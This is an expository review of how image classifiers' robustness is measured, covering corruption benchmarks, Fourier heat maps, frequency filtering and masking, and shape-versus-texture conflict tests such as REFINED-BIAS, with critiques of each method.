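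The name mCE is now used for two quantities. Saikia and colleagues divide by AlexNet's errors on the full ImageNet-C, but on a 100-class version they use the plain average error and also call it mCE. For the ResNet-50 of Hendrycks and Dietterich, the first method gives 76.7 and the second about 61. *CORE-STACK+* (2026), which describes a way to combine several networks, reports an mCE over 19 corruptions that is 4.2 points lower than that of a standard ensemble, with the largest gain, 7.4 points, on noise. It also subtracts the clean error from the mCE, which makes sense only if the mCE is a plain average error. *DINOv3* (2025) still tests on ImageNet-C, but it scores a linear classifier on top of a frozen network, so its results also depend on that added layer.

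## Testing which spatial frequencies a model uses

A corruption such as fog changes many spatial frequencies at once, so its spectrum alone doesn't show which of them a network depends on. More targeted tests change one frequency or one narrow band at a time, either by adding noise there or by removing the image's own content. These two methods can lead to opposite conclusions about the same network.

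### The Fourier heat map

Yin and colleagues make Fourier heat maps, which show how often a network makes mistakes when a single striped pattern is added to every test image.

1. Choose a frequency (i, j), meaning i complete waves across the image and j down it, and build the striped pattern U with that frequency.
2. Scale U so that its norm is 1. The norm is the square root of the sum of all the squared pixel values.
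3. Multiply U by a fixed strength v and, at random, by +1 or −1. Add the result to the test image, treating the red, green and blue channels independently.
4. Classify many test images altered in this way and record the error rate.
5. Colour the point (i, j) on a grid according to that error rate, then repeat for every other frequency.

In symbols, with r as the random sign and X as the original image:

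altered image = X + r · v · U(i, j)

For an image of N×N pixels, the pattern is, apart from a sideways shift,

U(i, j) at pixel (x, y) = (√2 / N) · cos(2π(ix + jy) / N)

The factor √2/N makes the norm equal to 1.

Yin and colleagues set v to 4 for CIFAR-10, whose images are 32×32 pixels, and to 15.7 for ImageNet at 224×224. The ImageNet value is larger only because the norm adds up over many more pixels. The wave is weaker at each pixel, changing brightness by up to about 0.10 in either direction on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.18 on CIFAR-10.

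The lowest frequencies lie at the centre of the map and the highest at the edges. The map is symmetric about its centre because each wave occupies two opposite points. Ordinary networks have low error in a small patch in the middle and high error almost everywhere else. On ImageNet, some waves with a norm of 15.7 cut accuracy to below 30%, and some with a norm of 24 cut it to below 10%, though people can still tell what the pictures show. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AUGMIX*, found the same pattern on CIFAR-10, where an ordinary network's error exceeded 80% at high frequencies. Their method, which trains on blends of several altered copies of each photograph, made the network much more robust at middle and high frequencies and no worse at low ones.

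The map is easy to misread because every wave has the same strength. Photographs have most of their energy at low frequencies, so a wave is much weaker relative to the image's own content at the centre of the map, where frequencies are low, than near the edge. A network can therefore depend heavily on coarse layout and still have a low error rate at the centre.

The main ImageNet maps of Yin and colleagues show only the central 63×63 points of a 224×224 grid, so they stop at 31 waves across or down the image, while the finest possible pattern has 112. Even the outer part of such a map covers frequencies that are fairly low for an image of that size. Papers also differ on which frequencies count as "low" and "high". *Sparsity-Adaptive Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026) counts a CIFAR-10 frequency as low if |i| + |j| is at most 8, and reports how much performance degrades in each range as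 well as showing the map.

A change in training often improves one part of a map and worsens another. *FastDINOv2* (2025) describes a training schedule that starts with coarse image content. The schedule considerably reduced the error near the centre of the map but made the model more vulnerable at middle-to-high frequencies.

### Filtering the images

A filter test removes some of an image's spatial frequencies. Yin and colleagues keep a square block of frequencies of width B and set the rest to zero. A low-pass filter with B = 45 keeps waves with up to 22 cycles across the image's width and 22 down its height.

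They trained and tested networks on severely filtered ImageNet photographs. Accuracy was above 30% with low-pass filtering, which made the pictures look like blobs of colour. It was above 50% with high-pass filtering, even though the remaining detail was nearly invisible and the researchers had to rescale each image's contrast to print it.

These figures show how much information about the class each part of the spectrum contains, but not whether an ordinary network uses that information. A network trained only on faint detail has to learn from it, while a network trained on complete photographs can ignore it.

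Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, tested networks on filtered images without training them on such images. They took 48 versions of ResNet-50 that differed only in their training and divided each one's accuracy on filtered images by its accuracy on clean ones, averaging this ratio over cut-offs at 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the spectrum. The standard ResNet-50 kept 63% of its clean accuracy on low-pass images. On high-pass images, even the best network recognised only about 9% of the pictures. Yin and colleagues used different filters, so the two studies can't be compared exactly, but the gap between this 9% and their figure of more than 50% is a fair indication of how much high-frequency information networks leave unused in ordinary training.

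Even in this version of the test, the filtered images are unlike the training photographs. A network might fail on high-pass images because they have so little contrast, even if it uses fine detail in normal pictures.

Training on filtered images is also a poor way to make a classifier prefer one frequency band, because the classifier then does badly on ordinary images. In *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) trained networks on high-pass CIFAR-10 images, and these networks classified only about 15% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly. Networks trained on middle frequencies classified about 33% correctly. The researchers attribute this to photographs having less energy at higher frequencies.

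### The trade-off between noise and fog

Training with added noise makes networks better at classifying noisy images and worse at classifying foggy ones. Yin and colleagues hypothesized that this happens because noise training teaches a network to ignore high frequencies and rely more on low ones, which fog disturbs most.

Part of the test used filter front ends, which are fixed filters that every image passes through before it reaches the network, in both training and testing. The experimenter therefore decides which frequencies the network can use. The table gives the accuracy of five ResNet-50s on ImageNet. Noise training added Gaussian noise of a random width up to 0.4 to the training images. The figures for corrupted images are averages over the five severities.

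| Test images | Ordinary training | Noise training | Low-pass front end | High-pass front end | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 76.2% | 74.3% | 70.8% | 75.0% | 77.3% |
| Gaussian noise | 44.9% | 69.6% | 49.0% | 39.8% | 58.0% |
| Glass blur | 41.9% | 52.2% | 60.0% | 34.6% | 50.7% |
| Fog | 57.2% | 47.4% | 40.3% | 64.6% | 65.3% |
| Contrast | 44.5% | 35.8% | 34.7% | 49.1% | 56.6% |

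Training with noise raised accuracy on Gaussian noise by almost 25 points and lowered it on fog by almost 10. As the hypothesis predicts, putting a low-pass filter in front of the network improved its scores on noise and blur and lowered them on fog and contrast, while a high-pass filter had the opposite effect. On CIFAR-10, the high-pass filter lowered accuracy on every corruption, with the largest drops on high-frequency ones.

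The widths of the filters complicate the comparison. The low-pass filter keeps a 45×45 block of the 224×224 frequencies, about 4%. The high-pass filter has a width of 223, so it discards only one row and one column of the grid, including the point for average brightness. The "high-pass" network therefore receives nearly the whole image. Its gain on fog shows that removing a very small part of the spectrum can help a great deal when haze covers the picture. This is a narrower finding than the claim that the network uses high frequencies.

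The low-pass result also suggests that noise training does more than make a network prefer low frequencies. Gaussian noise is equally strong at all frequencies, so a filter that keeps 4% of them should remove roughly 96% of the noise energy. Yet the network with this filter classified only 49.0% of noisy images correctly, about 69% of its clean accuracy, while the noise-trained network kept about 94% of its own. The noise-trained network must also have learned something else, such as tolerance of noise within the frequencies it still uses.

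Training with AutoAugment, a set of image alterations that an automated search chose to raise accuracy on clean images, can avoid the trade-off. Yin and colleagues removed its brightness and contrast operations because they overlap with the test corruptions, and the network still did better than the ordinary one on both noise and fog.

### Noise with the spectrum of fog

A corruption's frequency spectrum does not determine which training helps against it. Yin and colleagues showed this on CIFAR-10 by training networks on "fog noise", random noise whose typical strength at each frequency matches that of the changes the fog corruption makes to images. The networks' heat maps show that they became more robust to individual low-frequency waves, but they did worse than ordinary networks on the fog corruption itself at every severity.

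| Severity of fog | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 96.1% | 94.8% | 94.0% | 90.7% | 74.3% |
| Training on fog noise | 90.9% | 87.3% | 81.2% | 71.8% | 46.3% |

The researchers suggest that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies and lose little, because photographs have little energy there, but that it would lose most of the picture if it ignored low frequencies.

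Another possible reason is that fog is a structured pattern, whereas the waves in fog noise match fog's in strength but line up only by chance. Whatever the cause, a change in accuracy on fog can't be predicted from the fog's spectrum or from a heat map made with single waves.

### Critical band masking

In the 1940s the physicist Harvey Fletcher studied hearing by playing noise in a narrow band of pitches and checking whether it drowned out a sound. If it did, the listener must have been hearing the sound through a filter that included that band. Vision researchers later applied the method to letters. *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* (Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues, 2023) used it to compare people and neural networks on photographs.

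Fourteen people and 76 networks classified ImageNet photographs into 16 everyday categories. The people had unlimited time for each answer. The photographs were converted to greyscale, and their contrast was reduced to 20% to avoid clipping. Noise was then added in one of seven bands, each an octave wide (its highest frequency was twice its lowest), with centres from 1.75 to 112 cycles per image. Each band was tested at four strengths of noise, which made 29 conditions including one without noise.

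For each band, the researchers found the strength of noise at which accuracy fell to 50%. A band in which weak noise is enough is one to which the observer is sensitive. They fitted a bell-shaped curve to the seven thresholds, with frequency measured in octaves, and called this curve the observer's channel. Its width is the distance between the two points at half its height:

bandwidth in octaves = 2σ√(ln 4)

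where σ is the standard deviation of the fitted curve.

The human channel was 1.00 octave wide, from roughly 28 to 56 cycles per image. People's channels for letters and simple stripes are about as wide, which is surprising because objects in photographs vary much more in size and detail. The narrowest network channel, a vision transformer's, was 2.30 octaves wide, so its highest frequency was nearly five times its lowest. The widest was 5.98 octaves and covered almost the entire range tested. Subramanian and colleagues describe the network channels as two to four times as wide as the human one, though the widest is almost six times as wide. Noise coarser or finer than the human band can therefore make a network fail while hardly affecting people.

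Adversarial training widened the channel further. Across ResNet-50s trained with increasing amounts of it, the channel moved further from the human one as robustness to attack rose. In these networks, the channel's position, width and sensitivity together accounted for 66% of the variation in robustness to attack.

Gavrikov and Keuper found a weakness in the measurement. Adversarially trained networks do badly on low-contrast images, even without noise. If such a network classifies 52% of the greyscale, low-contrast images correctly, the weakest noise in any band might push it below 50%. The fitted curve would then be extremely wide, even though the network had no special sensitivity to any band. Some networks score below 50% without any noise, so every band counts as critical.

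To correct for this, Gavrikov and Keuper divided each accuracy by the network's accuracy on the noise-free low-contrast images. They also used all 50,000 validation images in every condition, compared with about 30 in the original study, and scored the networks on 1,000 classes. They found the opposite result. Adversarially trained networks had the narrowest channels, and across the 48 networks, those with narrower channels tended to be more robust to attack. Because they changed several things at once, we can't tell how much of the reversal comes from the contrast correction. But the original claim that adversarial training widens the channel is in doubt, since it depends on how the networks are scored. Both teams also chose the 50% threshold arbitrarily.

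The gap between networks and people has also shrunk. *VFA* (Darvishi-Bayazi, Arefin and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to more than 1,200 models. Larger models had narrower channels, as did models trained on the version of ImageNet with about 22,000 categories. Several models came close to the human width, and one version of the vision transformer BEiT-v2 matched the human curve, so the wide channels found in 2023 are not a fixed property of artificial networks. Models with narrower channels tended to be more accurate on unfamiliar kinds of image, but the correlation was loose (r = −0.4).

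### Frequency reliance and adversarial robustness

An adversarial attack can make only small changes to an image, so it concentrates them where they disrupt the network's output most. Researchers therefore compute the frequency spectrum of the changes made by successful attacks and treat it as showing which frequencies the network is most sensitive to.

Yin and colleagues found that attacks on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network were spread about evenly over all frequencies, while attacks on an adversarially trained one were concentrated at low frequencies. The heat maps show that an ordinary network is vulnerable at nearly every frequency. Blurring and JPEG compression therefore fail to stop attacks, which can use the frequencies that remain. These defenses had been expected to work because attacks were commonly believed to be a high-frequency phenomenon.

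Krishnamachari and colleagues derive the profile directly from the gradient, which states how much the network's loss would change if each pixel changed slightly. They take its Fourier transform and add up the squared strengths at each distance k from the centre:

sensitivity at frequency k = (power of the gradient at distance k) / (total power of the gradient)

Since standard attacks follow the gradient, attack spectra closely resemble these profiles. The profiles depend on the dataset, the network's design and its training. Ordinary ImageNet networks are sensitive to a wide range of frequencies, with a peak in the middle. CIFAR-10 networks are most sensitive to high frequencies, and networks trained on photographs of house numbers are most sensitive to low ones. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) similarly reports that an ImageNet vision transformer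 is less sensitive to high frequencies than its CIFAR-10 counterpart.

Adversarially trained networks have low-frequency profiles, which suggested that a preference for low frequencies might make a network robust. After Subramanian and colleagues published their results, a preference for the human band became a rival explanation. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, tested both ideas on neurally guided networks, which are trained to classify images while producing internal responses that resemble brain scans of people looking at pictures. Earlier work had found these networks harder to attack than ordinary ones, especially if the scans came from later stages of the visual system.

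The networks were ResNet-18s trained on 50 ImageNet classes. Seven had guidance from different brain regions and four were controls, including a baseline without guidance. For the ten networks other than the baseline, Shao and colleagues computed how the share of attack energy in each band differed from the baseline's, and correlated this difference with the gain in robustness. A rank correlation of 1 means the two orderings are identical.

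| Band (cycles per image) | Rank correlation with gain in robustness |
|---|---|
| Below 3.5 | 0.87 |
| 7 to 14 | −0.67 |
| 28 to 56 (the human band) | 0.98 |
| 56 to 112 | −0.81 |

These numbers show a correlation between attention to the human band and robustness. To test whether attention to that band causes robustness, Shao and colleagues trained new networks with 30% or 50% of the training images altered, keeping one band intact and scrambling the others with phase noise. Attack spectra confirmed that sensitivity shifted towards the intended band.

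Networks pushed towards the human band became easier to attack, especially with the stronger push. Networks pushed towards low frequencies became slightly more robust at best, even though their profiles had shifted much further than those of the guided networks. Combining both bands also made networks less robust than ordinary training did. In a further test, scrambling only the human band hurt robustness less than scrambling the lowest frequencies did.

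Shao and colleagues conclude that guidance by brain data makes the networks robust in some other way and changes their frequency profile as a by-product. The networks are small, and the team changed sensitivity only through the training images, so a built-in filter might behave differently. But the experiment is strong evidence against a causal reading of the near-perfect correlation. It also weakens Subramanian and colleagues' suggestion that narrowing a network's channel to match people's may make the network more robust.

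### Sensitivity to noise and use of the signal

Heat maps, masking and attack spectra all measure the effect of adding something to an image at a given frequency, but researchers often describe the result as the model's "reliance" on that frequency. *The Shape of Events* (2026) reports that low- and middle-frequency noise affects two networks about equally, and explains this by saying that one of them needs those bands to extract edges. That may be right, but a model can be sensitive to noise at a frequency without using the image's signal there, or use the signal and still tolerate the noise.

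Suppose a network has only two inputs, the low-frequency content of an image, with a strength of 1, and the high-frequency content, with a strength of 0.01. The network multiplies the first by 1 and the second by 5, adds them, subtracts 0.5, and answers correctly if the result is above zero. On the clean image the result is 1 + 0.05 − 0.5 = 0.55. A wave of fixed strength might subtract 0.3 from one of the inputs. If it changes the low-frequency input, the result is 0.25 and the answer is still right. If it changes the high-frequency input, the result is 0.55 − 1.5 = −0.95 and the answer is wrong. A heat map would show the network as sensitive only to high frequencies, even though the low-frequency input adds 1 to the clean result and the high-frequency input adds only 0.05.

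Deleting frequencies from the image instead gives the opposite result. Without its high-frequency content, the image scores 0.5 and the network classifies it correctly, while without its low-frequency content it scores −0.45 and the network misclassifies it. The network hardly uses the high frequencies, but it is vulnerable to changes in them because its training images contained so little high-frequency energy that a large weight there did no harm.

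A real network can also use a frequency band in which it resists noise. Krishnamachari and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on 25 ImageNet classes and tested them on images with all frequencies above 37 or above 20 cycles per image removed. The last row of the table is for a network trained with a penalty on sensitivity to middle and high frequencies.

| Training | Clean images | Up to 37 cycles | Up to 20 cycles |
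|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.6% | 77.2% | 54.2% |
| Noise added | 84.8% | 74.6% | 36.7% |
| Adversarial | 81.8% | 75.8% | 54.3% |
| Penalty on middle and high frequencies | 84.4% | 83.0% | 67.8% |

In this test, the noise-trained network did worst when fine detail was removed, even though noise training makes a network less sensitive to high-frequency noise. It may have learned to pick strong edges out of the noise, which still requires the frequencies that make edges sharp. The adversarially trained network, whose sensitivity is concentrated at low frequencies, lost about as much accuracy as the ordinary network.

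Low sensitivity to fine detail did go with little use of it on severely filtered CIFAR-10 images (up to 5 cycles), where the adversarially trained network scored 67.5% and the ordinary one 18.6%. The noise in the ImageNet experiment was also weaker than the noise Yin and colleagues trained with, which may matter.

Subramanian and colleagues note that masking a band with noise and filtering it out of the image also give different results in human observers. *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) ran both tests on two sizes of InternVL 3, a model that answers questions about images in words. Noise did the most damage at the frequencies where the models best detect faint patterns, and it did more damage than filtering. In *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026), by contrast, faint noise changed the answers of such models about half the time, whether it was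 low-frequency, high-frequency or spread over the whole spectrum. Because the effect was similar in all three cases, this result reveals little about which frequencies the models rely on.

Tests that remove or keep parts of the signal come closer to measuring which frequencies a model uses. *Towards Frequency-Based Explanation for Robust CNN* (2020) deletes one frequency component at a time and scores each by its contribution to the network's answer. In one CIFAR-10 example, the lowest frequencies had low scores. However, deleting one component at a time can miss redundancy, as can removing one cue at a time.

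In *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025) delete all but a small set of frequencies from images. For each class, a search tries many random sets on training images, keeps those on which the network does best, splits them into finer pieces and repeats. About 5% of the spectrum remains at the end. If the network still recognises a large share of the class's test images from that 5%, the researchers call the set a frequency shortcut. They found such shortcuts in both CNNs and transformers trained on ImageNet, although for many classes the network recognised almost none of the filtered images.

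Success on such strange images is good evidence, but the search can find more than one set of frequencies. When Wang and colleagues ran it five times on CIFAR-10, it selected different frequencies for aeroplanes in different runs, while the filtered images contained similar stripes at different angles. The network seems to have recognised the line-like look of an aeroplane, which many different sets of frequencies can produce.

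## Testing shape against texture with conflicting images

A frequency filter cannot separate an outline from the fur inside it. In the study where they named the texture hypothesis, Geirhos and colleagues tried to do this by editing the pictures. They collected 160 colour photographs of single objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 everyday categories, and made a grey copy, a solid black silhouette and a computer-traced line drawing of each. They also gathered 48 photographs of textures, three per category. For animals, these were mostly close-ups of skin or fur. Many manufactured objects have no distinctive surface, so for these the researchers used pictures filled with copies of the object, such as rows of bottles.

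Each person saw a picture for a fraction of a second, followed by a burst of patterned noise that limits further processing in the visual system. This makes the comparison fairer to CNNs, which process an image in a single pass. The person then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 category icons. Four CNNs trained on ImageNet classified the same pictures, and the researchers converted the networks' 1,000 labels to the 16 categories.

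People and networks named nearly all the colour, greyscale and texture pictures correctly. On silhouettes the networks were far less accurate than people, and on line drawings the gap was even wider. The good results on photographs and textures mean little, because the researchers had replaced any picture that one of the four networks got wrong. The unfamiliar format could explain the poor results on silhouettes and drawings, so Geirhos and colleagues turned to conflict images.

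### Making the images

Style transfer starts with a trained CNN, which processes one picture for its content and another for its style. In each of its layers, many detectors respond to different features, and each detector produces a map of how strongly its feature appears at every position. The maps of the content picture record what is where. To describe the style picture, the algorithm multiplies the maps in pairs and adds up the products over all positions:

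G(i, j) = sum over positions p of Fᵢ(p) × Fⱼ(p)

Fᵢ(p) is the response of detector i at position p. The sum discards the positions, so G measures which features occur together but not where. The algorithm then adjusts the pixels of a new picture until its maps resemble those of the content picture and its G values resemble those of the style picture.

The 160 objects and 48 textures allow 7,680 combinations. Geirhos and colleagues made 1,280 images, five for each of the 256 pairings of a shape category with a texture category. One person could classify them all in a 47-minute session. The analysis excludes the 80 images whose shape and texture come from the same category, such as a bicycle with bicycle texture, which leaves 1,200. The researchers asked participants to click on the category they saw and told them that no answer was right or wrong.

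To compute the shape bias, let S be the number of images that an observer assigns to the shape's category and T the number assigned to the texture's category:

shape bias = S / (S + T)

| Observer | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| People (10) | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

ResNet-152, DenseNet-121 and the very small SqueezeNet also mostly followed texture, as did a ResNet-101 trained on a different photograph collection, Open Images.

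Two control experiments used the same images with different instructions. Ten people told to ignore the texture and report the shape answered almost exactly like those given neutral instructions. Ten others, told to ignore the shape and report the texture, took longer (a median of 942 milliseconds against 828) and still often chose the shape. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024) puts the second group's shape bias at about 70%. People evidently find it very hard to ignore shape in these images.

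### Training choices that change the score

The CNN design does not force a network to prefer texture. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 directly on conflicting images, with either the shape or the texture as the correct label. The cleanest of their three image sets contained large letters made of small copies of another letter, so "shape" and "texture" differed only in scale. Both networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones, and AlexNet did so with fewer examples.

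Hermann and colleagues then examined a standard step in ImageNet training, which cuts a random piece covering 8% to 100% of each photograph and enlarges it to full size. They suspected that this destroys the global shape of large objects and leaves texture as the more dependable cue. When they always cropped around the centre instead, the shape bias of ResNet-50 rose from 19.5% to 28.4% and that of AlexNet from 28.2% to 37.5%, but ResNet-50's accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 76.6% to 70.7%.

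Changing how the training photographs looked had a larger effect. The table shows results for a ResNet-50 as the researchers added changes one at a time. The two middle columns give the shares of all conflict images that the network assigned to the shape's category and to the texture's category.

| Training | Shape bias | Shape answers | Texture answers | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
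| Standard | 19.5% | 11.7% | 48.4% | 76.6% |
| + colour distortion | 25.8% | 15.3% | 44.2% | 76.9% |
| + blur | 30.7% | 17.2% | 38.8% | 76.8% |
| + noise | 36.1% | 20.1% | 35.5% | 75.9% |
| + crops of at least 64% of the image | 48.7% | 29.1% | 30.7% | 73.5% |
| + alterations applied more often | 55.2% | 33.3% | 27.1% | 72.0% |
| + three times as much training | 62.2% | 38.3% | 23.3% | 71.1% |

Shape and texture answers add up to about 60% in the first row and about 62% in the last. The network matched one of the two cues about as often as before, but many of its answers moved from texture to shape. Its preference therefore did change, though its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by more than five points. Geirhos and colleagues had produced a larger shift, to 81%, by training on photographs repainted in the styles of random paintings.

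Changing the architecture had much less effect. Replacing every convolution in a ResNet-50 with attention, the operation that transformers use, lowered the shape bias from 23.2% to 20.2%.

Networks that classify by texture still contain information about shape. Hermann and colleagues froze trained networks and fitted a simple classifier to the activity of individual layers. Using the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, this classifier identified the shape of a conflict image 77.9% of the time and the texture 65.6% of the time, where chance is 6.25%. For ResNet-50, the figures were 66.2% for shape and 80.9% for texture. Shape became harder to recover from the layers closest to the output. These results are direct evidence of the latency problem that Baker and colleagues had raised.

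### Vision-language models and the wording of the question

A vision-language model joins an image encoder to a language model and answers written questions about pictures. Gavrikov and colleagues showed the conflict images to about twenty such models with the question "Which option best describes the image?" and a list of the 16 categories. Most had a shape bias between 52.9% and 73.8%, and GPT-4V was an outlier at 47.9%. The CLIP image encoder that many of them contain has a shape bias of about 60% on its own. The vision-language models also recognised the pictures better than older CNNs did. InternVL-Chat 1.1, for example, chose one of the two cue categories for 89.3% of the images.

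Neutral rewordings of the question hardly changed shape bias, which stayed between 59.2% and 60.2% across five versions for LLaVA-NeXT 7B. The instruction "Identify the primary shape in the image" often gave about the same result as the neutral question, while the same sentence with "texture" changed the answers more. The researchers also had a language model search for prompts that would raise or lower shape bias. The prompts it found moved InternVL-Chat 1.1's shape bias between 49% and 72% but hardly changed how often the model named either the shape or the texture. The search used the test images themselves, to show that such prompts exist, so prompts chosen in advance might have less effect.

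The 23-point range is close to the drop of about 26 points that the texture instruction produced in people. A shape-bias figure for a vision-language model therefore needs to be reported with its prompt, just as the human figure of 95.9% applies to a neutral instruction.

Some preferences are much harder to change with prompts. Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*, tested current open models on seven conflicts other than shape against texture, such as an object against a word written over it. For Qwen3.5-9B, an optimised prompt raised the share of answers that followed the written word from 12.0% to 98.5%. But a prompt asking for the foreground object raised foreground answers only from 52.9% to 68.4%, and one asking for the coarse layout of a picture with conflicting low and high frequencies raised low-frequency answers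 only from 55.8% to 63.1%.

Simple classifiers fitted to the models' internal activity recovered the written word and the object almost perfectly. They were much less accurate for the frequency cues and somewhat less accurate for foreground against background. A prompt can only make the language model use information that reaches it, so when a prompt fails to change which cue the model prefers, the image encoder may not have passed on the other cue in a usable form.

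Training with language may also increase reliance on shape. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that language guidance during training makes image encoders rely markedly more on shape, as measured on a small conflict set made from TinyImageNet. Gavrikov and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the only models known to match the human shape bias were classifiers built from generative models. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) likewise finds that generative models lean towards shape, but that the results differ greatly between object categories, a variation hidden by averaging over the 16 categories.

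### Objections to the images

The conflict test assumes that each picture contains one clean shape cue and one clean texture cue of comparable strength. Burgert and colleagues object first that the textures contain contours. In one of their examples, a boat is filled with "chair" texture that shows parts of actual chairs. A network that answers "chair" may have recognised the legs and backs of small chairs, which is local shape. The problem arises because Geirhos and colleagues often used pictures of many copies of an object as the texture for manufactured objects, which make up 11 of the 16 categories.

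Kim and colleagues tested whether conflict images separate shape from texture by comparing networks' accuracy on each category of these images with their accuracy on pure shape pictures. Accuracy on the shape cue correlated with accuracy on edge drawings but hardly with accuracy on silhouettes, so the shape cue consists mostly of local contours. Accuracy on the texture cue was also related to accuracy on the pure shape pictures, so the texture cue contains some shape too. A low shape bias is therefore partly a preference for one set of contours over another.

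Burgert and colleagues also point out that style transfer covers the whole picture, so a picture of an aeroplane with clock texture has clocks all over the sky too. A network that adds up local evidence from every position gets texture evidence from the entire image but shape evidence only from the part the object occupies. Hoak, Sheatsley and McDaniel (2024) argue in *Err on the Side of Texture* that networks depend heavily on texture, but they also consider the amount of texture in these pictures excessive.

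In a control experiment with 32 people in the original study, Geirhos and colleagues cut textures to the outline of an object and left the background white. People still followed shape, and the CNNs' preference for texture was weaker than on the style-transfer images. This supports the objection, although a sharp outline on a white background may also make shape easier to use. Geirhos and colleagues consider the result broadly consistent with their main experiment but much harder to interpret, because these images separate shape from texture less clearly.

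The last objection is that participants answered by clicking on icons showing object silhouettes, which may have drawn uncertain participants towards the shape. The controls cannot rule this out, since the participants who had to report texture apparently used the same response screen. But the icons alone seem unlikely to produce a score of 95.9%. When Kim and colleagues asked 22 people to name both cues in each conflict image, the participants named the shape correctly 78% of the time and the texture only 42%.

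Those figures raise a different problem, because they suggest that the texture cue is often unclear. Kim and colleagues measured how consistently people named each cue with Fleiss' kappa:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

P is the average share of rater pairs that give the same answer to an image, and Pₑ is the share expected by chance. κ is 1 when raters agree completely and 0 when they agree only as often as chance would produce. It was 0.73 for the shape cue and 0.29 for the texture cue. Yet people in the original study recognised nearly all the texture photographs before style transfer, so the transfer probably removed or obscured something that identified them. People may follow shape partly because it is the only cue they can name with confidence.

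Networks also recognise both cues poorly. A range of CNNs trained on ImageNet averaged 4% accuracy for shape and 21% for texture when scored on all 1,000 labels. Scoring only the benchmark's 16 categories raised the figures to 20% and 30%, but this can count an answer the network would not normally give. If its first choice is "rabbit", which is not one of the 16, and its second is "cat", the answer counts as "cat". The restricted figures are also hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper, because they imply a shape bias of about 40%, while nearly all the individual CNNs in its tables score below 30%.

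Restricting the labels is still defensible when comparing networks with people, who also had only 16 options. The full set of labels is better for comparing networks with each other.

### The ratio problem

The two models in the example from Kim and colleagues have the same ratio, 80%, but differ greatly in how often they match either cue. On the 1,200 images, the model with 8% shape and 2% texture answers scores 96/120 and matches neither cue 1,080 times. The model with 80% shape and 20% texture answers scores 960/1,200 and matches one of the cues every time.

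For the same reason, the score can rise without any real improvement on shape. Hermann and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to tell which way up a picture was, then fitted a new ImageNet classifier on top. Its shape bias was 32.3%, compared with 21.9% for the ordinarily trained network. It gave the shape's category for 14.2% of the images instead of 13.5%, and the texture's category for 29.8% instead of 48.2%. The drop in texture answers accounts for nearly all of the difference in shape bias. Kim and colleagues found a similar effect when they stored the numbers inside ResNets with less and less precision. Accuracy on ordinary photographs fell while shape bias rose, so the damaged networks appeared closer to human vision.

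Reporting S and T separately, as Hermann and colleagues did from the start, avoids much of this confusion. Gavrikov and colleagues, including Geirhos, report the shape bias together with the share of images on which a model names either cue. They warn that a model could reach a perfect shape bias by giving an unrelated label to every image it would otherwise have classified by texture.

### REFINED-BIAS

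Kim and colleagues propose replacing the whole test with REFINED-BIAS, a benchmark of 20 categories. Shape identifies the object in ten of them, such as the hourglass and the iPod, and texture does in the other ten, such as the strawberry and the cheetah. Each category has 300 images, for a total of 6,000.

For a shape image, a program finds the object, blurs its interior and draws the remaining contours as white lines on black. For a texture image, it cuts patches from inside the object, away from its outline, and rearranges them into a new picture. People then remove unsuitable images. Participants correctly named 99% of the shape images (κ = 0.98) and 87% of the texture images (κ = 0.80). The average ImageNet-trained CNN put the right label first for 46% of the shape images and 63% of the texture images.

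The score uses the rank r of the correct class among all the network's labels:

shape score = average over the shape images of 1/r

The texture score is the same average over the texture images. It gives partial credit when the correct class ranks just below first. If the correct class ranks first, second and hundredth for three images, the score is (1 + 0.5 + 0.01)/3 = 0.50, while top-1 accuracy is 0.33. Kim and colleagues also calculate a shape preference by dividing the shape score by the sum of both scores, but they publish the two scores separately. The table compares these scores with shape bias on the older images, using the 16 categories.

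| Network | Shape bias | Shape score | Texture score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-33 | 6.2% | 0.24 | 0.80 |
| VGG-16 | 11.3% | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 22.2% | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| ResNet-50, modern training recipe | 20.5% | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| ResNet-50, strong adversarial training | 73.8% | 0.43 | 0.50 |

BagNet-33 cannot use global shape and, as expected, recognises textures well and shapes poorly. The ordinary ResNet-50 is about equally good at both. The modern recipe, which blends pairs of training images among other changes, made the network much better at recognising shapes and somewhat better at textures, but its shape bias did not increase. Strong adversarial training raised shape bias to 73.8% even though it made the network worse at recognising both cues.

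Kim and colleagues go too far in treating this last result as an error of the older test, because the two benchmarks measure different things. REFINED-BIAS measures how well a network recognises each cue alone, on different categories of object, and never puts two cues in one picture. The ratio of the two scores therefore doesn't show which cue the network would follow in a conflict. An adversarially trained network can recognise both cues poorly and still follow shape when they conflict.

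The validation has a similar weakness. The researchers decided in advance which training methods should increase shape preference, leaving out adversarial training, and then judged the benchmarks by whether the results matched those expectations. REFINED-BIAS matched all of them. But when the researchers tried categories without a distinctive shape or texture, none of the methods expected to increase shape preference had a significant effect. White lines on black are also unlike photographs, so a failure on them is open to the same doubt as a failure on silhouettes.

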